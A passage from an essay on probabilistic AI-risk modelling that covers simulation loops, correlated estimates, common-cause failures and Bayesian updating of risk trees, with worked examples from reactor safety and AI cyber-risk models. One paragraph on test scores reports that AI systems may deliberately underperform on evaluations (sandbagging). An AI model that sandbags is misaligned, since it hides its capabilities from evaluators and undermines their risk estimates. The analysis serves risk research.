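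*A Model-based Approach* goes slightly too far in claiming that the median of a product falls whatever the shape of the distributions. Suppose two steps each have a 90% chance of having a probability of 100% and a 10% chance of having a probability of 50%. Each step's mean probability is 95%, so the product of the means is about 90%, but the median product is 100% because both steps are certain in 81% of cases. A chain of very likely steps can behave like this, so an analyst should report both the mean and the median rather than assume which is larger.

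### What the spread is good for

Froolow's better argument is about policy. Someone who might live in either a low-risk or a high-risk world has a strong reason to find out which, and an average doesn't show this. He compares the situation to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses each have a 50% chance of fire per year, and the others have a 1% chance.

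Adding some costs shows how much the information could be worth. Suppose there is a 20% chance that he wired the house, a fire would cost $200,000, and rewiring would cost $30,000 and remove the danger. The chance of fire in the first year is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%, for an expected loss of $21,600. Over one year, that is less than the cost of rewiring, so an owner who can't find out more should leave the wiring alone. An inspection would let the owner rewire only the bad houses, which lowers the expected cost to 0.2 × $30,000 + 0.8 × $2,000 = $7,600. The inspection is therefore worth up to $14,000. If every house had a 10.8% chance of fire, the average would be the same, but the inspection would be worth nothing.

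This reasoning works only if there is a fact to discover, like the name of the electrician. A repeated attack has a success rate, which is such a fact, but a one-off premise has no rate. *A Model-based Approach* suggests that a distribution over a degree of belief can still show how far new information might move the belief, and that a person who has to decide now should use the distribution's mean.

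Froolow's survey cannot supply that kind of distribution, because it asked for single figures, and people can give the same figure for different reasons. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that some respondents could not record their two-peaked views, such as that a probability was either very low or very high. The simulated spread therefore measures disagreement between people. Some of that disagreement may reflect facts that research could settle, but the survey does not show how much. The finding that most simulated worlds are low-risk is therefore weak evidence about the value of research.

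### Adding chance to the simulation

The procedure so far has a single loop, in which only the branch probabilities vary. In a double loop, the outer loop draws a set of branch probabilities, and for each set the inner loop plays out the events many times, deciding at random whether each step happens. For a single yes-or-no event, the inner loop adds only noise. If the six probabilities multiply to 3.6%, the catastrophe will occur in about 3.6% of the inner runs, but the multiplication already gives that figure directly.

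The inner loop matters when the result is a count or a total. Suppose attackers make ten independent attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and each success costs $2 million. If the analyst is sure of these figures, a single loop returns an expected loss of $1 million in every run. A double loop simulates individual years, of which about 60% have no damage and about 9% have $4 million or more.

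Murray and colleagues use a single loop in their model of cyberattacks, and mention the double loop as an extension they left out for simplicity. Their method is meant to support statements such as 90% confidence that the *expected* annual damage exceeds $1 billion, or a probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. A single loop can provide only the first, because the second concerns the damage in an actual year and so also depends on chance variation, which the single loop leaves out.

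### Whether simulation makes a claim more certain

Researchers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, have found that they must be extremely confident in every part of a long chain to be confident in its conclusion. If ten independent parts each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 90%. Murray and colleagues accept that this problem partly applies to their method, but believe that distributions and Monte Carlo simulation still let them make overall claims with high confidence.

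Without a simulation, an analyst might multiply the upper ends of the six 90% ranges in Carlsmith's tree, which gives about 31% when the parameters sum to 10. The simulation gives an upper end of 12%, because six independent draws are rarely all high. The narrower range is correct if the errors are independent. An analyst can also reach any level of confidence by making a weaker claim, for example that the risk is below 20% instead of below 10%.

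But simulation only shows the uncertainty that the analyst put in. With the narrowest distributions in the earlier table, the analyst could claim to be 95% sure that the probability of catastrophe is below 8.3%. If the experts were overconfident and the widest distributions were the right ones, the chance of exceeding 8.3% would be about 20%, not 5%. The simulation would not reveal this mistake, however many runs it used. A confident claim about the top event therefore needs evidence that the experts' ranges are wide enough.

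Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk when damage has a fat tail, meaning that rare events cause a large share of the harm. This is because their experts' answers describe uncertainty about an average, not the full range of individual outcomes. The researchers recommend modelling these rare events separately.

Suppose that 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $1 million and the other costs $1 billion, so the average is about $11 million. An expert who knew this average well would give a narrow range around it, and with one successful attack a year, every run of the simulation would produce a loss of about $11 million. The simulation would then put the chance of losing more than $500 million in a year at zero, when the true chance is 1%. An expert who thought only of typical attacks would do worse, because a best guess of $1 million would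 also put the average at about one-eleventh of its true value.

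## Handling dependence between branches

If a simulation draws each branch probability separately, it treats the errors in the estimates as unrelated, but Carlsmith's reviewers tended to lean the same way on some of his premises. How much this matters depends on what the experts already accounted for in their probabilities.

### Dependent events and dependent estimates

Two events are dependent if one happening changes the probability of the other. In Carlsmith's tree, a trillion-dollar AI failure (premise 4) might frighten governments into acting, which would make a complete loss of human power (premise 5) less likely. The failure would also be evidence that developers' safety methods don't work, which would make premise 5 more likely. An expert who correctly judges the probability of premise 5, assuming that premise 4 has happened, has weighed both effects, so the analyst can multiply the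 two probabilities without correcting for dependence.

Two estimates are dependent if the same gap in knowledge affects both. For example, nobody knows how hard advanced AI will be to control, and finding out would change the probabilities of several premises together. This dependence causes errors when the analyst replaces single numbers with distributions and draws from each one separately.

One example shows both. Suppose a disaster needs six steps, and the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each step has a probability of 80% in a dangerous world and 20% in a safe one, and within either world the steps are independent. Every step then has an average probability of 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.5<sup>6</sup> = 1.6%. The true probability of disaster is the average over the two worlds:

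$$\frac{0.8^6 + 0.2^6}{2} = \frac{0.262144 + 0.000064}{2} \approx 13.1\%.$$

The first calculation gives a result more than eight times too low because it uses 50% for every step, which is correct only for the first step. Each step that happens is evidence of a dangerous world and multiplies the odds of being in one by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After one step, the chance of a dangerous world rises from 50% to 80%, so the probability of the second step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

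| Step | Chance that the world is dangerous, given the earlier steps | Probability of this step, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 0.68 | 34% |
| 3 | 94.1% | 0.76 | 26% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 0.79 | 20.6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.80 | 16.4% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 13.1% |

An expert who gave these six conditional probabilities would get the right answer by simple multiplication, without ever mentioning the two worlds.

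Suppose the analyst instead runs a simulation in which each step's probability is equally likely to be 80% or 20%. If the simulation draws the six values separately, all six come out at 80% in only one run in 64, and the mean result is 1.6% again. If each run first picks a world and then uses that world's value for every step, the mean is 13.1%. Separate draws also distort the spread, putting the risk above 10% in only 1.6% of runs, although it exceeds 10% in half of the possible worlds.

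### Correcting for the same dependence twice

An analyst who knows about this problem can overcorrect. Take just the first two steps, with correct conditional probabilities of 50% and 68% and a product of 34%. Suppose the analyst adds uncertainty to both, making the first 20% or 80% and the second 38% or 98%, and has them rise and fall together because both depend on the kind of world. The mean product is then

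$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.38 + 0.80 \times 0.98}{2} = 43\%.$$

This is too high because the 68% already includes the shift towards a dangerous world that follows from the first step, and the linked draws add it again.

The analyst has to know which question the experts answered. They may have estimated how likely step 2 is *given that step 1 has happened*, allowing for everything they don't know. In that case the analyst can multiply the averages of their answers, and drawing each step's probability separately gives the right mean, though not necessarily the right spread. If they instead estimated how likely step 2 is *in a dangerous world*, the simulation has to draw the kind of world once per run and use it for every step. Mixing the two kinds of answer can make the result too low or too high.

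Ignoring dependence instead overstates the risk when any one of several routes is enough to cause catastrophe. Suppose dangerous and safe worlds are equally likely, and each of six routes has an 80% chance of opening in a dangerous world and a 20% chance in a safe one. Treating the routes as independent gives a risk of 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup> = 98.4%. The true figure is 86.9%, because all six routes are more likely to stay closed if the world is safe. The same figures apply when survival requires six steps, each with these chances of failing. Accounting for shared uncertainty about the world therefore raises the estimated risk when catastrophe requires every step, but lowers it when survival does.

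Routes can also overlap because they share a step. Suppose two routes both begin with a break-in that succeeds half the time, and each then needs a further step with a 40% chance. Each route has a 20% probability, and treating them as independent gives a 36% chance that at least one succeeds. But both routes fail if the break-in fails, so the correct figure is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 32%, assuming the further steps are independent. Murray and colleagues avoid this error by calculating shared steps once instead of combining the totals for whole routes.

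### If the probabilities are unconditional

Sometimes nobody can say what the experts assumed. A panel may have judged each step in isolation, or a published tree may not state its conditions. The probabilities then only set limits on the result. For *n* steps,

$$\max\big(0,\; p_1 + \cdots + p_n - (n-1)\big) \;\le\; P(\text{all steps}) \;\le\; \min(p_1, \ldots, p_n).$$

The upper limit holds because the probability that all the steps occur cannot exceed that of the least likely step. The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one step does not occur is at most the sum of the separate probabilities that each does not. The probability that all of them occur is therefore at least 100% minus that sum.

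If Carlsmith's six credences were unconditional probabilities, the probability of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. It would be 40% if premises 3 and 5, which each have a credence of 40%, always held together and the other four held whenever they did. It would be 0 if premises 3 and 5 never held together. Carlsmith's own estimate of 5.1% doesn't have this problem, because his credences are conditional. But the same six figures from someone who ignored the conditions would support almost no conclusion.

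A little more information narrows the range. If the earlier steps never make a later one less likely, each conditional probability is at least as high as the unconditional one, so the joint probability is at least 5.1%. If an expert also says that premise 5 has a 70% probability given premise 3, the joint probability is at most 0.4 × 0.7 = 28%. The range is also much narrower when every step is very likely. If six steps each have a 95% probability, the probability that all six happen is between 70% and 95%, and it is 74% if the steps are independent.

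### Two valves with one uncertain failure rate

Reactor analysts encountered the problem of dependent estimates when they modelled identical parts. George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan explained it in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981). Suppose an accident requires two identical valves to fail, and an analyst estimates both valves' failure probability from the same records. The valves may be physically independent, but if the records understate the probability for one, they understate it for the other too. This link between the estimates is called state-of-knowledge correlation.

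Let *Q* be the uncertain failure probability that the two valves share. For any given value of *Q*, both fail with probability *Q*<sup>2</sup>, so the analyst needs the mean of *Q*<sup>2</sup>. The definition of variance gives it directly:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = E[Q^2] - (E[Q])^2, \quad \text{so} \quad E[Q^2] = (E[Q])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Q).$$

A simulation that draws a separate value for each valve returns only the squared mean and leaves out the variance. In the two-worlds example, each step has a mean probability of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, so the probability that two steps happen together is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, as the table shows.

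The missing variance can be much larger than the squared mean when failures are rare and poorly understood. Reactor analysts often describe such a probability with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. They state its width as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so an error factor of 10 means that the logarithm has a standard deviation of

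$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 10}{1.645} \approx 1.40.$$

For a lognormal distribution with median *m*, the mean is *m*e<sup>σ²/2</sup> and the mean of the square is *m*<sup>2</sup>e<sup>2σ²</sup>. The correct answer is therefore larger than the squared mean by a factor of

$$\frac{m^2 e^{2\sigma^2}}{m^2 e^{\sigma^2}} = e^{\sigma^2} \approx e^{1.96} \approx 7.1.$$

Squaring a median failure probability of one in 10,000 gives one double failure per 100 million demands on the valves. Drawing each valve's probability separately from the distribution gives 7, and using the same draw for both valves gives the correct figure of 50. The estimate from separate draws would be too low by a factor of only 1.6 with an error factor of 3, but by a factor of about 360 with an error factor of 10 and three valves that must all fail.

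Errors this large cannot occur with the probabilities in Carlsmith's tree. A probability never exceeds 1, so its square never exceeds the probability itself. For two steps that share a mean of 40%, the correct figure is therefore at most 2.5 times the squared mean. But the error grows over a longer chain, and in the two-worlds example it reaches a factor of 8.4 over six steps.

The correction is an established part of reactor analysis. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, covers it in guidance designed to accompany the NRC's guide to uncertainty. But Wilson and Hunt (2000) argue that analysts misunderstand which data count as correlated. In their view, the standard treatment is too pessimistic even when analysts use it as intended, and assuming no correlation is more realistic.

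The formula holds if both valves share one unknown failure probability, but the distribution may instead describe differences between valves. Suppose half of all valves fail once in 100 demands and half once in 10,000. If a plant's two valves come from the same batch and are either both good or both bad, they fail together about 50 times in a million demands. If the plant picked each valve separately from a mixed stock, the figure is about 26 in a million, and it is correct to draw each valve's failure probability separately. An analyst should therefore ask whether learning the true rate for one part would reveal the rate for the other.

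### Four remedies and their costs

Asking good conditional questions is the easiest way to handle dependence between branches. When that isn't enough, or when the right spread is also needed, the analyst can build the dependence into the model using one of several methods, which differ in how many extra judgements they require.

| Remedy | Extra numbers needed for six steps | Dependence it represents |
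|---|---|---|
| Shared parent with two states | 7 | A cause that the analyst can name |
| Common-cause factor | At least 1 for each group of similar parts | Joint failures, whatever their cause |
| Copula | Up to 15 correlations, plus a choice of type | Links between uncertain quantities |
| Sampling whole experts | None | Disagreement between experts |

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it, and each variable has a table of probabilities. In the two-worlds example, the kind of world would be a shared parent with an arrow to each step. The network needs one probability for the parent and two for each step, which makes 13 instead of six.

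Adding a parent to Carlsmith's tree can correct for the same dependence twice, because his 40% for premise 5 already assumes premise 3. Suppose, for illustration, that advanced AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Premise 3 has a probability of 70% if control is hard and 10% if it is easy, which averages to Carlsmith's 40%. Using the same pair of values for premise 5 would count the dependence twice and raise the total from 5.1% to 8.0%. Given premise 3, the chance that control is hard is 0.35/0.40 = 87.5%. Values of 45% and 5% for premise 5 then fit his credence, since 0.875 × 45% + 0.125 × 5% = 40%.

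With those values and his other credences unchanged, the total stays at 5.1%. Unlike the product alone, the network shows that the risk is 10.1% if control is hard and 0.2% if it is easy. An analyst can use this difference to judge how much research on whether control is hard would be worth.

The drawback is that someone has to identify the shared cause and estimate the probability of every step in each of its states. The tables also grow quickly. A variable with ten yes-or-no parents needs a row for each of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 combinations. Jackson and colleagues add that a standard network cannot contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

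**Common-cause factors.** Reactor engineers can't list every fault that might disable two pumps at once, such as a bad batch of parts or a mistake in maintenance. The simplest solution, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fraction β of each pump's failures comes from causes that disable both. If *q* is the probability that one pump fails, then both fail with a probability of approximately

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^2.$$

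With *q* = 0.001 and β = 10%, this gives about 101 double failures in a million demands. Assuming independence would give one in a million. Nearly all the risk comes from the first term, which contains *q* only once, so uncertainty about *q* does not raise that term's mean. Even with an error factor of 10, ignoring the state-of-knowledge correlation in the second term would lower the total by only about 5%. An analyst with limited time should therefore look for common causes before refining the correlation between estimates.

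Estimating β requires records of joint failures. Chatri, Azhar and colleagues explain in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* that such failures are so rare in reactors that countries have to combine their operating experience to learn about them. Dependence is even harder to estimate for earthquakes, which shake every part of a plant at once. If each of two pumps has a 10% chance of failing in an earthquake, the probability that both fail is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always fail together. The NRC began a research project on this dependence because the assumption made about it can change an earthquake study's conclusions. Many specialists had long thought that the method needed improving but could not agree how.

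There is no comparable record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate β, but the idea still helps an analyst look for weak points. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat prevention of a catastrophe and recovery from it separately, but warn that the two may not be independent because both may rely on the same institutions and infrastructure. An analyst who gives each a 10% chance of failing and multiplies to get 1% is assuming that no shared cause would disable both.

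A copula is a function that links several distributions while leaving each one unchanged. In every run of a simulation, the analyst draws correlated numbers between 0 and 1 and uses each as a percentile. If the number for premise 3 is 0.9, premise 3 takes the 90th percentile of its own distribution. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, recommends copulas for modelling AI in multi-stage processes, such as delivery chains, when the stages involve continuous quantities like cost or delay. He notes that automating part of a process can change both how often each stage fails and how the stages depend on each other.

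A copula is useful when the analyst believes that several estimates are linked but cannot name the cause. The correlations are hard to choose, however. If two steps each have an equal chance of being 20% or 80% likely, the mean product of their probabilities is 25% with no correlation, 29.5% with a correlation of 0.5 and 34% with a correlation of 1. Analysts can't determine which correlation is right from data on the steps of an unprecedented catastrophe. The type of copula also affects the estimate, because a Gumbel copula links high values most strongly and a Clayton copula links low ones, and high values contribute most to the risk in a chain of steps.

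A simulation can take every value in a run from the same expert, which keeps each person's answers together without asking the experts extra questions. But this misses links within one person's uncertainty. Suppose every expert thinks the six steps either all have a 20% probability or all have an 80% probability, with equal chance, but describes each step separately as equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The simulation still returns 1.6%, because it draws the chosen expert's six values independently.

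### Independence in AI risk models

Participants in the 2026 workshop thought these remedies were rare in practice. Jackson and colleagues report that most AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this assumption is seldom justified. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But a model with ten parameters would need up to 45 correlations, each of them uncertain, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including them. That is a reason to model a few strong shared causes, but a poor reason to set all 45 correlations to zero, which is also an assumption about each pair.

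SaferAI's cyber models partly account for dependence between steps. Murray and colleagues ask experts to assume that the previous step succeeded and that the AI has a particular score on a test of hacking skill, which works like a shared parent. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 60% chance of success if the AI is strong and 20% if it is weak, and the two are equally likely. Using the average of 40% for each step gives the whole attack a 6.4% chance of success. Calculating the two cases separately gives 21.6% and 0.8%, which average to the correct figure of 11.2%. If the test shows which kind of AI the attackers have, the analyst can use the right case and avoid this error.

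Some dependence remains within each step. Attackers may need to move between computers several times, and a method that works once will probably work again. If the first move succeeds 70% of the time and each later one 95%, all three moves succeed 63% of the time, compared with 34% if the moves were independent at 70% each. Murray and colleagues ask for a single probability that covers every use of a technique, which leaves the experts to make this calculation in their heads. They also model each step as a complete success or failure, although an attacker might get in but leave traces that make later steps harder.

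The models also omit a direct link between the probability of success and the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that easier attacks would probably attract more people. Suppose each group of attackers makes four attempts a year, each success costs $2 million, and there are equally likely to be 20 groups with a 2% success rate or 80 groups with an 8% success rate. Multiplying the averages (50 groups and 5%) gives an expected loss of $20 million a year. The correct figure is $27.2 million, the average of the losses in the two cases ($3.2 million and $51.2 million). The omission probably matters less in SaferAI's models than in this example, because the experts estimate both quantities for the same test score, and each run of the simulation takes both from the same expert.

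It is less clear how the models treat other shared causes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes adding a common parent for causes such as an attacker's skill. Elsewhere it mentions both common parents and copulas, but says that the cyber example leaves out "these more advanced methods" for simplicity. A reader would have to inspect the individual networks to find out which causes they include.

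The test score may be the most important shared cause. Evaluators may fail to bring out everything an AI system can do, or the system may deliberately perform below its ability (sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would reveal a huge common cause of underestimated risk, with more influence than any other parameter. In the three-step attack, suppose the AI tests as weak but has a 20% chance of being strong. The attack succeeds 0.8% of the time if the AI is weak and 21.6% if it is strong, so the correct estimate is 0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 21.6% = 5.0%. Taking the test at face value gives 0.8%, and averaging the probability of each step before multiplying gives only 2.2%. The same hidden strength would raise the risk in all nine cyber models, so adding more scenarios based on the same tests would not average out the error.

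## Updating the tree with new evidence

The experts' branch probabilities are priors, so new evidence should change them. Bayes' rule updates each one by multiplying the weight on each possible value of the probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that value were correct, then rescaling the weights to total 100%. This works well for a step that can be observed many times, but the estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened still depends mostly on the prior.

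### Counting outcomes at one branch

Suppose an expert's curve for a branch is Beta(*a*, *b*), and the step then happens in *k* out of *n* trials. If the branch probability is *p*, the chance of that sequence of results is *p*<sup>k</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>n−k</sup>. Multiplying this by the height of the expert's curve gives

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1} \times p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k} = p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+n-k-1},$$

which is the curve Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). The analyst simply adds the occurrences to *a* and the non-occurrences to *b*. The new mean is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*), so the prior counts for as much as *a* + *b* trials.

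The Beta(5, 7) curve fitted earlier to a best guess of 40% has a mean of 41.7% and has the same weight as 12 trials. If the step happens in 9 of 12 new trials, the curve becomes Beta(14, 10). Its mean is 58.3%, halfway between the old mean and the 75% observed in the new trials.

The same evidence moves a wider prior further. If an event occurs in three out of three trials, the mean of a Beta(40, 60) prior rises from 40% to only 42%. An expert who reached 40% by giving equal weight to 10% and 70% would move to 70%, because three occurrences in a row are 343 times as likely at 70% as at 10%.

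The formula requires comparable trials, which means that each has the same unknown probability and, once that probability is fixed, one result does not affect the next. A useful test is whether the order of the results matters. If attackers failed ten times, changed their tools and then succeeded ten times, a single count of 10 out of 20 would describe neither period. A hundred runs of one AI system on one task would pass this test, but they would only measure how often it succeeds at that task, while the branch may concern attacks on many different targets. Jackson and colleagues also expect attacks made without AI to become harder to find, which would leave analysts without comparable trials for the baseline.

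The prior must also exclude the evidence the analyst is about to add. If an expert has already lowered her estimate because of a quiet decade, applying the formula to that decade counts it twice.

### When nothing has happened

Suppose three analysts estimate the annual probability of a disaster, starting from different priors. The table shows their mean estimates after four possible records.

| Prior | Prior mean | No events in 80 years | No events in 800 years | 1 event in 80 years | 24 events in 80 years |
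|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform curve | 50% | 1.2% | 0.12% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.6% | 0.06% | 1.9% | 30.2% |
| Beta(0.05, 4.95) | 1% | 0.06% | 0.006% | 1.2% | 28.3% |

With no events, the mean is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). When *n* is large, this is close to *a*/*n*, so the ratio of two analysts' estimates approaches the ratio of their values of *a*. The first and third analysts' estimates differ by a factor of about 20 after both 80 and 800 quiet years. A single event reduces that factor to two. If the event is frequent, as in the last column, the choice of prior has little effect on the estimate.

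No choice of prior is neutral here. Statisticians often use Beta(1, 1) or Beta(0.5, 0.5) when they want the data to dominate, yet after 80 quiet years the first gives twice the probability that the second does. Both also start from an annual probability of 50%, which few people would believe of a rare catastrophe. The third prior starts from a more realistic 1%, but its final 0.06% depends heavily on the expert who chose it.

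A quiet record does set an upper bound on the annual probability, which falls from the 6% given earlier for 50 quiet years to 3.7% for 80. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets such a bound, whereas most AI risks have too little data to set one. The years must also be comparable, so the decades before advanced AI existed put no upper bound on the danger from it.

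### Evidence about the disaster as a whole

Counting how often one step happens gives evidence about the probability of that branch. The absence of a disaster is evidence about the probability of the top event, and it affects the branches differently.

In the earlier example, two necessary steps each have a probability of either 20% or 80%, and the four combinations give disaster probabilities of 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%. If one trial passes without a disaster, the analyst multiplies each combination's equal starting weight by its probability of no disaster (96%, 84%, 84% and 36%). After rescaling, the weights are 32%, 28%, 28% and 12%. Each step now has a 40% chance of being an 80% step, so its mean probability falls from 50% to 44%.

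| What the analyst learns from one trial | Mean for step 1 | Mean for step 2 | Probability of disaster in the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| No disaster, cause unknown | 44% | 44% | 17.9% |
| Step 1 did not happen | 32% | 50% | 16% |
| Step 1 happened, step 2 did not | 68% | 32% | 21.8% |

In the second row both steps become less likely, because either could have stopped the disaster. A step's probability falls further when the analyst was more uncertain about it beforehand. If the analyst had known that step 1 had a probability of exactly 50%, it would have stayed at 50%.

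The two estimates are also no longer independent. If step 1 has an 80% probability, the chance that step 2 does too is 12/40 = 30%. If step 1 has a 20% probability, the chance that step 2 has an 80% probability is 28/60 = 47%. A trial without a disaster is less probable if both steps are likely, so learning that one step is likely lowers the chance that the other is. Multiplying the two new means therefore overstates the risk, giving 19.4% instead of the correct 17.9%. After ten trials without a disaster, it gives 9.2% instead of 8.1%. The analyst has to keep weights on combinations of branch probabilities instead of updating each branch alone.

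This correlation does not arise when any one of several routes is enough to cause disaster. A trial without a disaster then shows that none of the routes led to one, so the analyst can add one non-occurrence to each route's count and still treat the routes as independent.

### A fault tree for spacecraft re-entry

Analysts seldom see every event in a tree. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (De Persis, Bosque and colleagues, 2019) describes how to use partial observations by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of unseen events that fit what analysts did see.

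In their small example system, the top event happens if event 1 happens, event 2 happens, or events 3 and 4 both happen. Suppose observers know that event 1 did not happen, that event 3 did, and that the combination of 3 and 4 did. Event 4 must then have happened too, but they don't know whether event 2 did. The probability of this observation is (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>3</sub>*p*<sub>4</sub>, so the observation updates the probabilities of events 1, 3 and 4 but not that of event 2.

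The study's main case is the Automated Transfer Vehicle (ATV), a European cargo spacecraft that might explode as it falls back through the atmosphere. Its fault tree has eleven basic causes, such as a leaking valve or an overheated battery, and uses only OR gates. To save the engineers' time, De Persis and colleagues asked them for a numerical range for only one cause in each of three groups, and for comparisons such as "moderately more probable" for the others. The resulting priors gave a 17% chance of explosion per re-entry. All five ATVs came down without exploding, and De Persis and colleagues report that this evidence lowered the estimate to 10%.

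That fall is too large to be consistent with the study's priors. In a tree with only OR gates, a re-entry without an explosion counts as one non-occurrence of every cause, so the Beta formula applies exactly. After five such re-entries, each of the six battery faults goes from Beta(2.7, 113.7) to Beta(2.7, 118.7), and its mean drops from 2.3% to 2.2%. The same calculation for all eleven causes gives a 16.5% chance of explosion. Each cause's prior carries as much weight as more than a hundred re-entries, so five real ones barely change it.

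De Persis and colleagues also simulated how quickly data would correct a very bad prior. They used a uniform curve for each cause, which no expert had proposed. This prior implies an explosion on 99.95% of re-entries, while the true rate in the simulation was 17.1%. The table compares their published averages, for re-entries in which observers see every cause, with those from the Beta formula.

| Re-entries observed | Published average estimate | Average from the Beta formula |
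|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 18.4% | 84% |
| 20 | 17.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 17.6% | 25% |

The first row is easy to check. After one re-entry in which none of the causes occurs, each cause has the curve Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third. The chance that at least one of the eleven occurs at the next re-entry is 1 − (2/3)<sup>11</sup> = 98.8%. If a cause had occurred, the figure would be higher.

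The mistake probably lies in the study's simulation method, which moves each probability in random steps on the log-odds scale. This method requires a correction factor that the printed formula omits. Omitting it has the same effect as subtracting 1 from both parameters of every prior. This would explain the 10%, and also the quick recovery from the uniform prior, because the subtraction cancels that prior completely.

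With the correct arithmetic, the estimate is still about 50% above the true value after a hundred fully observed re-entries. An estimate from a confident expert who is wrong can take even longer to correct. If the expert's prior is Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%, and the true probability is 10%, the posterior mean will be around 5.5% after 100 trials and 9.1% after 900.

The study's practical conclusion holds despite the mistake. A team tried to film the first ATV re-entry from aircraft, at considerable cost, but De Persis and colleagues found that such detailed observation adds little to the risk estimate. When any one cause is enough for an explosion, a re-entry without an explosion already shows that none of the causes occurred.

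### Near misses

Detailed observation is more useful when a disaster needs every step, because how far an incident got can determine whether the risk estimate rises or falls. With a third step of the same kind added to the two-step example, the risk starts at 12.5%. If an incident stops at the first step, the estimate falls to 8%. If it passes the first two steps and stops at the third, the estimate rises to 14.8%, although neither incident ended in disaster.

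The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has applied this idea since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When a plant reports a serious fault, analysts take a model of that plant, treat the fault as certain, and recalculate the probability of damage to the reactor core. They call the incident a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

A hypothetical plant type shows how much such records can add. Suppose a meltdown requires an initial fault, which happens once in ten years, and then the failure of two safety systems, each with a prior of Beta(1, 99). The estimated risk is one meltdown in 100,000 years of operation. Counting meltdowns would barely change that estimate after 1,000 years without one. But those years would include about 100 initial faults. If the first safety system failed in four of them, its curve would become Beta(5, 195), with a mean of 2.5%.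 The second system would have worked all four times, which would lower its mean only from 1% to 0.96%. The estimated risk would then be 2.4 meltdowns in 100,000 years, more than twice the original estimate.

A near miss provides evidence only about the steps it reached. In this example, there are only four trials of the second safety system, so the probability on its branch still depends almost entirely on the prior.

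Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI. Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are poorly documented, that developers may publicise successes more than failures, and that the usual registers of software vulnerabilities don't record whether AI played a part. Missing cases distort the estimate as well as leaving less data. If the plants had recorded all four failures of the first safety system but only half of the 100 initial faults, the mean for that system would have been 3.3% instead of 2.5%. Participants in the 2026 workshop suggested collecting AI incidents through a trusted third party, on the model of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies were reluctant to give data directly to regulators.

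### When a step has happened

If one of Carlsmith's one-off premises comes true, the analyst sets its probability to 1. Granting the first two premises raises the product from 5.1% to

$$0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 = 9.9\%,$$

provided the later credences stay fixed. The mere fact that the first two premises hold is no reason to change those credences, since they already assume it.

How a step happened can also change the probabilities of later steps, because each later credence is an average over all the ways the earlier premises could have come true. Suppose, for illustration, that the systems in premise 1 were equally likely to arrive early or late in the period to 2070, and that the last four premises together had a 15% probability after an early arrival and 4.8% after a late one. The average is 9.9%. The early figure is higher because there is more time before 2070 for something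 to go wrong. If the systems do arrive early, the analyst should use 15% instead of the average. The later probabilities may also depend on who built the systems first and what safety methods existed by then. The analyst should therefore describe what happened and ask the experts about the remaining steps again.

Evidence often bears on a premise without settling it. In that case the analyst can multiply the premise's odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the evidence is if the premise is true as if it is false. Carlsmith's 40% for premise 3 means odds of 2 to 3. A research result that was three times as likely if the premise were true would raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%, and the product from 5.1% to 8.6%. Someone still has to judge the factor of three, and the same result may also change the probability of premise 5.

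### Benchmark scores as evidence

SaferAI's experts gave a separate answer for each level of AI capability, so an analyst can update a branch probability when an AI gets a new test score. Murray and colleagues define each level by the hardest task the AI can solve more than 90% of the time, and the analyst can interpolate between levels.

Suppose the experts give a branch a probability of 30% if AI can solve the second task and 50% if it can solve the third. When a new AI system solves the third task, the analyst changes the branch from 30% to 50% without consulting anyone. In October 2025, when the best systems solved 55% of the tasks on one test and 12.5% on the other, Murray and colleagues found that AI increased the estimated risk in seven of their nine models.

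The analyst uses the score to choose which of the experts' answers to apply. The score does not show whether those answers are right, so the mapping from scores to probabilities is itself an expert prior. More testing could establish exactly which tasks an AI system can solve, but the 30% and the 50% would still be judgements about attacks that nobody has observed. There is little earlier research to check these judgements against. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) found hardly any work that connects AI benchmarks with risk assessment.

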